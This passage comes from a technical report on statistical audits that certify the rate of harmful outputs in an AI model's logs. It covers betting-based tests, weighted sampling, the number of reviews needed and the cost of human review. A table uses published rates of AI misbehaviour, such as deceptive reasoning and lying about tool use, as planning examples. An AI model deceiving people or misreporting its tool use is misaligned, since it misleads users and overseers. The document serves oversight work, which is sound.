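Several other methods give a valid result at any stopping time, and most of them are also bets. The table shows how many reviews each needs to certify the running example at α = 5% when the sample contains no harmful outputs and when it contains exactly one.

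| Method | No harm found | One harmful output found |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stake | 2,990 | Never, short of reading nearly everything |
| Constant stake of 0.8 | 3,740 | 5,740 |
| ALPHA, with p_0 = 0.02% and d = 5,000 | 3,520 | 6,200 |
| Prior-posterior ratio, uniform prior | 12,300 | 15,200 |
| Prior-posterior ratio, universal-gambling prior | 8,000 | 11,300 |
| Empirical-Bernstein sequence | 6,100 | 7,500 |
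| Hoeffding sequence, tuned for this sample size | 618,000 | 618,000 |
| Exact boundaries, earliest stopping | 2,990 | 12,300 |
| Exact boundaries, no stopping before 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,820 |

In their paper on sampling without replacement, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas derive the prior-posterior-ratio method for labels of 0 or 1. The auditor assigns a prior probability to each candidate number of harmful outputs and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each review. The wealth against a candidate is its prior probability divided by its updated one, so the auditor excludes a candidate once its probability has fallen by a factor of 20. The guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong, provided the auditor fixes it in advance and gives every candidate a nonzero probability.

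They recommend a uniform prior to people who have no idea of the true value, but it works poorly when harm is rare. A uniform prior treats a log that is 70% harmful as just as likely as one that is 0.02% harmful, so it gives the first output a 50% chance of being harmful. The wealth against a rate of 0.1% then halves when the first output proves harmless, and falls to $0.003 after 1,000 harmless outputs before it starts to recover. A prior concentrated on low rates avoids this. With the standard beta-binomial prior, the method places the same bets as ALPHA's estimate, except that ALPHA keeps the estimate below the tolerance. The prior-posterior view is therefore mainly useful for choosing the stakes, and it also gives upper and lower limits on the rate without further work.

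The Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein sequences, from the same paper, give interval limits by an explicit formula, which makes them easy to compute and check. The Hoeffding sequence uses only the fact that labels lie between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for as much variation as coin flips, and in the example an auditor using it would need to read 62% of the log. The empirical-Bernstein sequence measures the variation in the sample, and does far better because nearly all the labels are zero. Its explicit formula requires a cautious cap on the stake, which is one half in the recommended version. In the later simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, direct betting matched or beat both sequences.

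Ryu and Wornell (2024), in *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors*, handle the unknown rate differently, using universal gambling. In this idea from information theory, a bettor spreads money over every constant strategy and so does nearly as well as the best one in hindsight. For sampling without replacement, the paper reports a confidence sequence that is always at least as tight as the prior-posterior ratio's and ranked the colours in an urn about 26% faster in simulation.

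That version wrongly recalculates all the past bets at each step as if the latest remaining average had applied from the start, so the wealth no longer comes from a fair game. For example, if a log has two outputs, one of them harmful, and the harmful one is drawn first, the remaining harm rate is zero, and the formula divides by it. The wealth against the true rate of one half becomes infinite, and the method excludes the true rate after one draw. The same happens if the first draw is harmless. Using the remaining average that applied at each draw repairs the method, but with the same prior the result is identical to the prior-posterior ratio, so the claimed advantage disappears. The prior is still useful. It favours rates near 0 and 1 and reduces a clean run from 12,300 reviews to about 8,000.

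### Exact stopping boundaries

Kato and Nakagawa (2026), in *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees*, use stopping boundaries computed before the audit instead of bets. For each number of reviews, the boundary is the largest number of problems the auditor can have found and still stop. They choose the boundaries so that, for a population exactly at the tolerance, the chances of wrongly stopping at each point add up to no more than the risk limit. Among the boundaries that meet this condition, they pick the ones that let the audit stop earliest.

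When harm is rare, stopping as early as possible is a poor goal. An audit designed to do so can first stop after 2,990 clean reviews, but that chance to stop uses almost all of the 5% risk, leaving about 0.001%. If the reviewer has found one harmful output by then, the audit can't stop until about 12,300 reviews, more than twice as many as with a constant stake of 0.8.

Kato and Nakagawa also allow for a minimum sample size, which largely solves this. If the auditor may not stop before 4,000 reviews, certifying a clean sample at that point uses a risk of only 1.8%, and the remaining risk lets the auditor certify a sample with one harmful output at about 4,820 reviews. But a rule that stops as early as possible in both cases leaves almost no risk for samples with two harmful outputs. A constant stake also uses nearly all of its 5% risk, since the wealth grows in tiny steps and barely overshoots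 $20. The main benefit of exact boundaries is that the auditor can choose how to allocate the risk.

The auditor must make that decision in advance, because redrawing the boundaries after seeing results voids the guarantee. A bettor, by contrast, can change the stake during the audit. Kato and Nakagawa note that the US government's audit manual already advises auditors to plan sample extensions beforehand. They estimate the boundaries by simulation, using 1,500 to 10,000 simulated audits in their examples, which is too few to measure a leftover risk of 0.001%. For labels of 0 or 1, calculating the probabilities exactly would be better.

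They tested the approach on public data about misstated company accounts, replaying each audit in 1,000 random orders. For 2014, when 4 of 5,627 records were misstated and the tolerance was 1%, the audit correctly accepted the population every time, after 429 reviews on average. For 2000, when 1.27% of 6,752 records were misstated, the audit took 913 reviews on average and wrongly accepted the population in 4.6% of runs. In these tests, either answer counted as acceptable if the true rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the tolerance. A certificate can't allow such a margin above the tolerance, so a log audit would need their one-sided version, which has no such margin.

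### Several policies at once

Most providers have more than one policy. Suppose a provider has 20, each with a tolerance of 0.1%, and the reviewer checks every sampled output against all of them. The auditor runs 20 games on the same sample, one for each policy.

If the provider wants to certify that the log meets every tolerance, each game only needs to reach $20. As with the pairs of candidates in an election audit, no correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a false certificate requires a $20 win against a policy that is at or above its tolerance. The games don't need to be independent, and they may reach $20 at different times. The audit takes as long as the slowest game.

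Such a certificate does not cover the total share of outputs that break at least one policy. If twenty policies each have a harm rate of 0.09%, 1.8% of all outputs could break some policy. To limit that share too, the provider needs another game, in which an output counts as harmful if it breaks any policy.

Publishing a list of the policies that passed raises the risk of a false claim. If all 20 rates were exactly at the tolerance, each policy would wrongly pass about 5% of the time, so the list could contain one false entry on average. If the games were independent, the chance of at least one false entry could be as high as 64%. The same problem arises when a provider reports an interval for every policy and wants all of them to be right. Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the risk limit by the number of statements. Each of the 20 games then has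 a limit of 0.25% and must reach $400. Since 400 is 20 squared, this doubles the length of a clean run, to about 5,970 reviews.

Ryu and Wornell describe a tighter joint method that doesn't depend on their faulty formula. It tests complete combinations of candidate rates, one for each policy, and excludes a combination once the average wealth across the 20 games reaches $20. A single game at $400 is enough, and so are 20 games at $20 each, which would not be enough under the Bonferroni correction. The remaining combinations always lie within the Bonferroni intervals, but they are harder to publish because they generally don't reduce to a separate interval for each policy.

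### Restarted and unreported audits

The freedom to stop at any time applies only to a single game that starts with $1. A provider whose audit is going badly may be tempted to discard the sample, draw a new one and start again with another $1. Each restart gives a bad log another 5% chance of passing.

Repeating an audit until the log passes takes especially few reviews with the largest stake. Suppose a log has exactly 1,000 harmful outputs and should fail. The provider stakes the maximum, stops at the first harmful output and starts again. Each attempt takes about 950 reviews on average and has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, or roughly 13,000 reviews, the log is more likely than not to have received a certificate. Each audit was valid, and a reader who sees only the last one could not detect the earlier attempts.

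The simplest remedy is to continue the original audit, which keeps all the evidence and avoids reading any output twice. If the provider must draw a new sample, perhaps because it has lost some of the records, the new game can start with the money left from the old one. Stark multiplies wealth in this way to combine independent samples from different parts of an election. For example, a stake of 0.8 leaves about $0.44 after 3,000 reviews that found two harmful outputs. Wealth would then have to grow by a factor of 45 in the second sample, instead of 20.

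Selective publication has the same effect as restarting audits. If 20 providers each audit a log that is exactly at the tolerance, about one of them will pass by chance. If only that provider publishes its result, every published certificate is false, although each audit kept to its risk limit. A single provider that audits a new log each month can produce the same effect. If all 12 logs in a year are at the tolerance, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can be as high as 46%. To keep the yearly chance of any false certificate below 5%, the provider would have to divide the risk limit by 12, so that each month's wealth must reach $240. Readers can check whether it did this only if the provider announces every audit before the first draw and reports the ones that failed.

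## The weighted version from financial auditing

The test described so far counts every output equally. A provider that weights each reply by the number of people who saw it needs a test for a weighted average, and may want to favor widely seen replies when choosing which ones to review. Shekhar and colleagues built such a test for auditing company accounts. It works with any weights and almost any way of drawing the sample, because the calculation corrects for differences in how likely each output is to be drawn.

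### Correcting for unequal draws

Before each review, the auditor gives every unread output i a probability q_t(i) of coming up next. These probabilities add up to 1. The auditor then draws one output at random, the reviewer labels it, and the test records

Z_t = h_i w_i / q_t(i),

where i is the output drawn. Dividing by the probability keeps the draw fair. If one reply is twice as likely to come up as another of the same weight, it counts half as much when it does.

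To find the average value of Z_t given everything reviewed so far, multiply each possible value by its probability and add up over the unread outputs:

E[Z_t] = Σ q_t(i) × h_i w_i / q_t(i) = Σ h_i w_i.

The probabilities cancel, leaving the total harm in the unread outputs, which equals θ minus the harm found so far. This holds for any probabilities the auditor chooses, provided that every unread output that could be harmful has some chance of being drawn, a condition Shekhar and colleagues leave unstated. If the auditor gave a harmful output a probability of zero, its term would drop out of the sum, Z_t would be too low on average, and the audit could pass a log that should fail.

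The auditor can change the probabilities during the audit, as long as the new ones are set before the next draw. After finding a harmful reply, for instance, the auditor can make other replies to the same user more likely to be drawn.

### The bet and its limits

To test a candidate harm rate m, the auditor works out how much harm would still be unread if m were the true rate:

ρ_t(m) = m − harm found so far.

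This is a total, measured as a share of the whole log, whereas μ_t in the equal-weight test was an average over the unread outputs. If m is the true rate, Z_t is equal to ρ_t(m) on average, so a bet on the difference is fair. For a certificate, the candidate is the tolerance θ0 and the bettor bets that harm is lower. Each review multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ_t(ρ_t(θ0) − Z_t).

If θ is at or above θ0, Z_t is on average at least ρ_t(θ0), so the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then applies as before, and the auditor certifies the log when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α.

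Shekhar and colleagues prove that the candidate rates against which the wealth is still below 1/α form a confidence sequence for θ. This holds for any rule that sets the draw probabilities and stakes from earlier reviews only. A poor rule makes the audit longer, but the chance of ever wrongly excluding θ stays at most α.

The stakes must still keep the wealth from becoming negative. Let c_t be the largest possible value of Z_t. Since no label exceeds 1, this is the largest w_i/q_t(i) among the unread outputs. A bettor on low harm does worst when Z_t = c_t, so the stake can be at most 1/(c_t − ρ_t). A bettor on high harm, with the multiplier 1 + λ_t(Z_t − ρ_t), does worst when the output is harmless and Z_t = 0, so that stake can be at most 1/ρ_t.

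Shekhar and colleagues write the bet in the second form but print the limit that belongs to the first. Suppose the candidate rate is 90% and Z_t can't exceed 1. The printed limit allows a stake of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a harmless output would then multiply the wealth by 1 − 10 × 0.9 = −8, which breaks the ban on debt. The printed range also excludes negative stakes, which in this form are the bets on low harm. A certificate depends on those bets because only they can win money against a rate that is too high.

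The betting rule that Shekhar and colleagues recommend avoids both problems because it allows negative stakes and scales each one to keep the wealth positive. For equal weights, *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives the correct limits for both directions.

The recommended rule switches sides according to the results, so the bettor can also win money against θ0 when the harm rate is above θ0. For a certificate, an auditor who watches only the game against θ0 must therefore restrict the bettor to bets that the harm rate is below θ0.

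### Drawing in proportion to weight

The simplest rule gives each unread output a probability proportional to its weight:

q_t(i) = w_i / W_t,

where W_t is the total weight of the outputs still unread. This is the dollar-unit sampling of financial auditors, with repeats excluded. The method is still in everyday use: GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the guide for audits of US federal agencies, includes example paperwork for it under the name monetary unit sampling.

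If replies are weighted by views, the auditor can pick a random view from the record and give the reviewer the reply that appeared in it, picking again if the reviewer has already read that reply. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) proves that skipping repeats this way gives the right probabilities.

With these probabilities, Z_t is h_i × W_t, so it cannot exceed W_t. No other rule guarantees a smaller maximum, because the average of w_i/q_t(i) over the possible draws is always W_t, and the largest value can't be below the average.

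A low ceiling matters for an upper limit because it lets the bettor stake more on harmless outputs. At the largest stake, a harmless output multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − ρ_t/c_t), so doubling c_t roughly halves the gain from each clean review. (The largest stake on high harm, 1/ρ_t, doesn't depend on the draw probabilities at all.)

Suppose 1,000 of the log's million replies each had 50 times the average audience. The tolerance is 0.1% of all views, and the reviewer finds no harm. If the auditor draws replies in proportion to their views and the bettor makes the largest stake, the audit takes at most 2,995 reviews, whatever the weights. If every reply is equally likely to be drawn, it takes about 139,000. Just 20 of the popular replies make up 0.1% of all views, and an equal-chance sample has to be that large before the probability of missing all 20 falls to 5%. A better bet wouldn't help,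 since any valid test has to allow for the possibility that those 20 are the harmful ones.

Drawing in proportion to weight also turns the weighted test back into the familiar one. Substituting h_i × W_t for Z_t gives the multiplier

1 + λ_tW_t(μ_t − h_i),

where μ_t = ρ_t/W_t is now the weighted average label that the unread outputs would have at the tolerance. This is the bet from the equal-weight test, with λ_tW_t as the stake, so the auditor can choose stakes in the same way, for example with ALPHA's running estimate. If all weights are equal, it is exactly the test of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

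That is fortunate, because the betting rule of Shekhar and colleagues works badly when harm is rare. It divides the sum of the past differences Z − ρ by the sum of their squares, then scales the result. After a run of harmless outputs with a tolerance of 0.1%, each difference is about −0.001, so the ratio is about −1,000. Without scaling, that would be a stake of 1,000 on low harm, when the limit is about 1. The scaling factor therefore determines the actual stake, and Shekhar and colleagues don't give a formula for it. If it only just keeps the wealth positive, the first seriously harmful output will wipe out nearly all of that wealth.

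### Reading in batches

Review teams work in parallel, so results don't arrive one at a time. Shekhar and colleagues suggest drawing a batch of outputs and updating the wealth once, by the average result. This is valid but wastes reviews when harm is rare, because a clean batch of 100 raises the wealth only as much as a single clean review. Weight-proportional draws don't depend on the labels, so the auditor can instead draw the whole reading order in advance, let the team read in parallel, and enter the results one at a time in that order, so that all 100 clean reviews raise the wealth. Each stake must follow a rule that uses only the results earlier in the order.

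A reviewer may also prefer to read whole conversations, since a reply often makes little sense alone. Election auditors similarly sample whole batches, such as ballot boxes, when officials report votes only by batch. Stark showed how to draw batches with probability proportional to an upper bound on what each could contribute to the total. In a log, each conversation's weight would be its share of all replies, and its label would be the fraction of its replies that are harmful. The weighted average of these labels is then the fraction of all replies that are harmful.

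Drawing whole conversations requires more reading. If a million replies come from 100,000 conversations of ten replies each, a clean audit at the largest stake takes about 2,950 conversations, or 29,500 replies, instead of 2,990 single replies. This is because the test must allow for the worst case, that all the harm is in 100 conversations. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes the same problem in elections, where batch audits generally require the most reading because the ballots in a batch are not a random mixture. Drawing conversations makes sense if the reviewer would have to read most of a conversation anyway to judge one reply.

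### Bounds that hold with certainty

Part of what the auditor learns involves no chance at all. The weights of the reviewed outputs are known, and every unread label lies between 0 and 1. After t reviews, the harm rate therefore can't be lower than the harm already found, and can't be higher than that harm plus all the unread weight:

harm found ≤ θ ≤ harm found + unread weight.

Shekhar and colleagues call these the logical bounds. The auditor can combine them with the confidence sequence by keeping only the rates that satisfy both, and carry the tightest limits forward from one review to the next. This doesn't use up any of the risk limit. As in the equal-weight test, either bound can settle the audit without a bet. All of this assumes that the reviewer's labels are correct, since a single missed harm can make a "certain" bound false.

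If the auditor allowed no risk of error, the best plan would be to read the outputs from heaviest to lightest until the upper bound was low enough. In a log of a million equally weighted outputs with a tolerance of 0.1%, this would take at least 999,001 reviews. The bounds are far more useful when a few outputs have most of the weight.

The auditor can also mix the two approaches. A reply with more than 0.1% of all views could, if harmful, put the log over the tolerance by itself, and there are at most 999 such replies. The auditor can have all of them read first, without a random draw, if the stake on those reviews is zero. These reviews leave the wealth at $1 but update the harm found and the unread weight, and the betting then starts on the remaining replies.

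### Eight replies worked by hand

Suppose a small log contains eight replies with 100 views in total. The auditor weights each reply by its views and uses a tolerance of 30% and a risk limit of 5%.

| Reply | Views | Harm label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0.2 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 1 |
| G | 5 | 0 |
| H | 5 | 0 |

The true harm rate is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 7%, but the auditor knows only the views. The auditor draws in proportion to views and always stakes half the largest amount allowed. Suppose the first three draws are A, C and B.

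| Draw | Reply | Unread weight before the draw | Z_t | ρ_t at 30% | Stake | Wealth afterwards | Certain bounds on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.71 | $1.21 | 0% to 60% |
| 2 | C | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.67 | $1.58 | 2% to 52% |
| 3 | B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 | 2.27 | $2.58 | 2% to 32% |

At the second draw, reply C has 10 of the 60 unread views, so its probability is 1/6 and Z_t = 0.2 × 0.10 ÷ (1/6) = 0.12. The largest stake is 1/(0.60 − 0.30) = 3.33, and half of that is 1.67. The wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 1.67 × (0.30 − 0.12) = 1.30. It grows even though the reply is mildly harmful, because a log at the tolerance would produce a higher Z_t on average. The harm found is now 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, and 0.50 of the weight is unread, so the bounds are 2% and 52%.

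We can check the proof with the same draw. Before the draw, the unread harm is 0.07. Z_t can be above zero only if the draw picks C or F. C gives 0.12 with probability 1/6, and F gives 0.60 with probability 1/12, so the average Z_t is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, which equals the unread harm.

After three draws, 30% of the views are unread, and 28 of those 30 points would have to be harmful for the log to be at the tolerance. The fourth reply is harmless five times out of six, and a harmless reply certifies the log. It multiplies the wealth by 8, to about $20.67, and lowers the certain upper bound to 27% or less. If the fourth reply is F instead, the wealth halves to $1.29 and the upper bound stays at 32%. The fifth reply must then be harmless, which lowers the bound to 27% or less and certifies the log, although the wealth is still under $9.

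If the auditor had given the eight replies equal chances, Z_1 could have reached 0.40 ÷ (1/8) = 3.2 if reply A had turned out to be fully harmful. The largest first stake would have been 0.34 instead of 1.43, and a harmless first reply could have raised the wealth by at most 10% instead of 43%.

### How the method did in simulations

Shekhar and colleagues compared weight-proportional with equal-chance draws on invented accounts. Either 20% or 80% of the transactions were large, typically 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. In half of the settings, the large transactions were 40% to 50% misstated and the small ones 0.1% to 1%. In the other half, these ranges were swapped. Sampling again stopped once the interval was at most 5 points wide, at a risk limit of 5%, and each setting had 500 trials.

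Weight-proportional draws gave narrower intervals in all four settings and needed noticeably fewer reviews. The advantage was greatest when only a fifth of the transactions were large. With equal-chance draws and no logical bounds, the interval became narrow enough only after every transaction had been reviewed.

Weight-proportional draws again needed far fewer reviews in a test with 250 transactions and real weights, taken from house sales in King County, Washington. The misstatements were still artificial. Shekhar and colleagues gave a tenth of the houses arbitrary values and trained a model on those houses to generate values for the rest.

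Another experiment compared betting with weighted versions of the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein sequences on 200 transactions. Betting gave the narrowest intervals in every setting. Shekhar and colleagues set the target width at 20 points here because at small widths all three methods reached the logical bounds and stopped at nearly the same time. The experiment that added AI predictions of the misstatements also used 200 transactions, with a target width of 5 points.

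These simulations differ greatly from an AI log. In a list of 200 items, a few dozen reviews can establish a large part of the total with certainty, but 3,000 reviews of a million equally weighted outputs leave 99.7% of the weight unread. The simulated misstatement rates were also much higher than the harm rates AI companies report. The stated ranges imply overall rates from about 0.6% to 45%, or 6 to 450 times a tolerance of 0.1%. Every simulated transaction was at least slightly wrong, whereas almost every label in a real log would be exactly zero. These differences don't affect the case for drawing in proportion to weight, which follows from the ceiling on Z_t. But the review counts in these experiments can't be used to plan an audit of rare harm.

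## How many reviews a rare harm requires

An audit is cheapest when the reviewer finds nothing harmful. The auditor can then certify once a log at the tolerance would produce such a clean sample with probability at most α. In a very large log, that probability is about e^(−nθ0) after n reviews, so the auditor needs about

n = ln(1/α)/θ0

reviews. At α = 5% the numerator is 2.996, so the cost is roughly three divided by the tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times stricter makes the audit ten times longer. A stricter risk limit costs much less, since going from 5% to 0.5% adds only 77%.

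For a finite log, let K = Nθ0 be the smallest number of harmful outputs that should make the log fail. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator:

n = (N − (K − 1)/2) × (1 − α^(1/K)), rounded up.

They prove that this formula never gives too few reviews and, at a 5% risk limit, gives at most three too many. The table applies it to a log of a million outputs.

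| Tolerance θ0 | K | Simple rule, ln(1/α)/θ0 | Clean reviews needed | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | 299 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,996 | 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,957 | 29,512 | 3% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 299,573 | 258,865 | 26% |
| No harmful output at all | 1 | 2,995,732 | 950,000 | 95% |

The exact probabilities agree. With 1,000 harmful outputs in the log, the chance of missing them all is 5.004% after 2,989 reviews and 4.999% after 2,990. The last row can be checked without a formula, because a single harmful output is equally likely to be anywhere in the reading order and so has a 5% chance of being among the last 50,000 outputs.

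### When the size of the log starts to matter

The reviewer must read a share of about 1 − α^(1/K) of the log, which depends on K but not on N. Ruling out 100 harmful outputs requires reading about 3% of any log, ruling out 30 requires 9.5%, and ruling out three requires 63%. When the share read is small, the number of reviews is lower than under the simple rule by a percentage roughly half that share. In *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, Rivest (2006) suggests that the saving becomes significant once the simple rule requires reading more than about 10% of the list, which happens when K is below 30, or when the tolerance is below 0.003% in a log of a million.

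Tests that send prompts to a model have no finite list of outputs to review in full. For such tests, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out harm rates of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% with 95% confidence takes 299, 2,995, 29,956 and 299,572 clean trials, respectively. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all of them 12% of the time, even if the prompts were independent. Prompts written from shared templates tend to produce correlated results, which makes a suite less informative. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a suite is about as informative as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. An audit that draws single outputs at random from a closed log avoids this loss.

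### Why no sampling plan can do better

The number of reviews limits the chance of finding a rare harm even when the auditor chooses outputs by topic, by user, or with a rule that adapts to what the reviewer finds. Suppose such a plan certifies a harmless log of N outputs after n reviews. Each output has some chance of being reviewed, and these chances add up to n. The chances for the K outputs least likely to be reviewed therefore add up to at most Kn/N, and the probability that the reviewer reads any of them is no higher than that sum.

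Now take a second log that differs only in that those K outputs are harmful. It is at the tolerance and should fail. But whenever the reviewer misses all K, every result is the same as in the clean log, so the auditor certifies. This happens with probability at least 1 − Kn/N, which a valid audit must keep at or below α. So

n ≥ (1 − α)N/K = (1 − α)/θ0.

At a tolerance of 0.1%, the auditor needs at least 950 reviews, however they are chosen. Using earlier results to choose what to review next doesn't lower this minimum, because every review of a clean log finds no harm.

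The bound is exact for K = 1, at 950,000 reviews, but for larger K it is about a third of the number in the table. A sharper argument closes the gap using a symmetry that Aslam and colleagues point out. The chance that n random reviews miss K fixed outputs equals the chance that K randomly placed outputs all fall outside a fixed set of n reviews. So if the harm is placed at random, every set of n reviews is equally likely to miss it. Some placement must be at least as bad for the auditor as the average, so every plan needs at least the 2,990 reviews that plain random sampling needs. A plan that sometimes stops early and sometimes late still needs about 2,990 on average, because each further review reduces the chance of a miss by less than the one before.

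The only way around this is an assumption about where harm can be. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001%, or ten outputs in a million, and the provider can establish that only 10,000 of the outputs could possibly break the policy. The auditor then needs 2,588 clean reviews from those 10,000 instead of 258,865 from the whole log. If the assumption is wrong and ten harmful outputs are elsewhere, the audit will certify the log every time. (A classifier score is a less absolute way to use the same kind of information, and the next section takes it up.)

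Evidence about the model can also take less effort to gather than evidence about the log. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harm, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output would be that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But this supports a claim about what the model can be made to do, and a log may contain harmful outputs that no campaign tried to provoke.

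### The cost of being close to the tolerance

Few real logs are perfectly clean. When some outputs are harmful and the bettor makes the best stake, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

g = θ ln(θ/θ0) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − θ0))

per review, and it has to reach ln(1/α), so the average audit takes about ln(1/α)/g reviews. Statisticians call g the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that when draws are independent, no sequential test with the same risk limit can have a lower average.

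For a tolerance of 0.1% and α = 5%, the averages are as follows. The last column allows for sampling without replacement.

| True harm rate | Growth per review, g | Average reviews, very large log | Average reviews, log of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 2,995 | 2,990 |
| 0.02% | 0.00048 | 6,300 | 6,200 |
| 0.05% | 0.00015 | 19,500 | 19,200 |
| 0.08% | 0.000022 | 139,000 | At most about 124,000 |
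| 0.09% | 0.0000052 | 578,000 | At most about 371,000 |

A provider whose true rate is half the tolerance needs more than six times as many reviews as one with a clean log, and at nine tenths of the tolerance the reviewer has to read a large part of the log. When the true rate is close to the tolerance, the number of reviews is roughly 2θ0 ln(1/α)/(θ0 − θ)², so halving the gap between them quadruples the number of reviews. Election audits follow the same square law. *ClipAudit* (2017) quotes an estimate of 2 ln(1/α)/m² ballots for the BRAVO audit, where m is the winner's margin. This gives 115 ballots for a 60–40 result at a 10% risk limit, but a close race can require a full count.

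These averages apply when the stake is the best one for the true rate. Having to learn that rate requires extra reviews, and Agrawal and colleagues show that some of them are unavoidable as the rate approaches the tolerance.

### Published rates as test cases

The table illustrates this with rates that AI companies have published. It treats each rate as accurate and assumes a large log counted in the same unit as the rate.

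| Behaviour | Published rate | Tolerance | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reasoning by o3 | 4.8% | 10% | 160 |
| Lying about tools by GPT-5.4 | 0.207% | 0.5% | 2,700 |
| Harassment by GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.056% | 0.1% | 25,800 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, Claude | 0.076% | 0.1% | 95,200 |
| Rarest misbehaviour OpenAI tracked | About 0.001% | 0.01% | 44,700 |

The number of reviews depends as much on the tolerance as on the rate. Harassment is rarer than lying about tools, but certifying it here takes almost ten times as many reviews because its rate is more than half the tolerance. If the provider could do only 5,000 reviews on average, it would have to raise the harassment tolerance to about 0.18%.

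The number of reviews needed also varies widely around these averages. In the harassment example, the standard deviation is about 19,000 reviews, so a provider that budgets for exactly 25,800 will often run out of money before it gets a certificate.

Some published figures can't be used for planning. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for its referral count. Without the number of conversations, nobody can turn that count into a rate.

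### How much people can read

Social media moderation gives some idea of how fast people can review. Moderators in India routinely had to assess about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* describes a limit of 50 seconds per item, or 576 items in eight hours without a break. In Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*, former moderators reported a slower pace of 100 to 300 items a day, with an expected error rate of 2% to 5%.

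| Clean reviews needed | Person-days at 1,500 a day | At 576 a day | At 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,990 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 29,512 | 20 | 51 | 148 |
| 258,865 | 173 | 449 | 1,294 |
| 950,000 | 633 | 1,649 | 4,750 |

The fastest pace is probably unsuitable for an audit. The Queensland study found that moderators under time pressure chose items they could judge quickly and left the complex ones. If reviewers did this in an audit, the outputs they reviewed would no longer be a random sample, and the skipped ones may be the harmful ones. The auditor should assign outputs in the order drawn and count any that reviewers skip as harmful. Even the error rates expected at YouTube are at least 20 times a tolerance of 0.1%, so careful review of long or technical replies will need to be slower still.

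The cost of an audit varies even more than the time it takes. The Kenyan moderators in Zeale's account earned about $1.50 an hour. At 50 seconds per item, that is two cents a review, or about $62 in wages for 2,990 reviews. If an expert paid $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each output, the same audit would cost about $50,000, and certifying a tolerance of 0.001% would cost $4.3 million, even if the expert found no harm.

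### Claims a provider can afford

Ruling out common violations takes few reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether staff understand AI-written research, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure if a quarter of cases fail. For harmful outputs, certifying a tolerance of 1% takes about 300 reviews that find no harm, which one person can do in a few days. A small team can certify a tolerance of 0.1% if the true rate is well below it. Five reviewers each reading 300 outputs a day could complete 30,000 reviews in 20 working days, enough to certify a tolerance of 0.01% if they find no harm.

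Small logs can support much stronger claims, because K is small even when the tolerance is moderate. If a hospital has 2,000 chatbot replies from one week, 1,900 clean reviews are enough to certify that none is harmful, and reviewing the remaining 100 removes the sampling risk. However, splitting a large log into small ones doesn't reduce the total number of reviews. Certifying ten logs of 100,000 outputs at 0.1% each takes about 29,500 clean reviews in total, almost the same as certifying the combined log at 0.01%, because in both cases the auditor has to rule out 100 harmful outputs that could be anywhere.

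Unequal weights reduce the number of reviews needed when a few outputs carry most of the weight. Suppose 1,000 replies out of a million receive 90% of all views, the rest share the remaining 10% equally, and the tolerance is 0.01% of views. Using the certain bounds described by Shekhar and colleagues, the auditor has the 1,000 popular replies read first. If none is harmful, the log reaches the tolerance only if at least 0.1% of the other replies are harmful, and ruling that out takes about 2,990 more clean reviews. The total is about 4,000 reviews, compared with 29,512 for equal weights. A provider that gives high-stakes topics most of the weight can save reviews in the same way.

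Severity labels alone don't shorten an audit that finds no harm, because any harm in the unread outputs could be of the highest severity. They do shorten an audit when the harm that reviewers find is mild. If 0.1% of outputs each have a severity of 0.2, the harm rate is 0.02%, and a constant stake of 0.95 certifies the log against a tolerance of 0.1% after about 4,050 reviews on average. If the same harm rate comes entirely from outputs of severity 1, the average is about 6,300 reviews, even with the best stake.

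Random review is impractical for certifying the rates of very rare harms in large logs, and these harms may be the ones that matter most. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that a model with a harm rate of one in a million still produces about one harmful output a day if it answers a million queries daily. Certifying that a log of 30 million answers has a harm rate below one in a million would take about 2.85 million clean reviews. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible, even for machines, at probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At one in a billion, a human audit of a sufficiently large log would need about three billion clean reviews.

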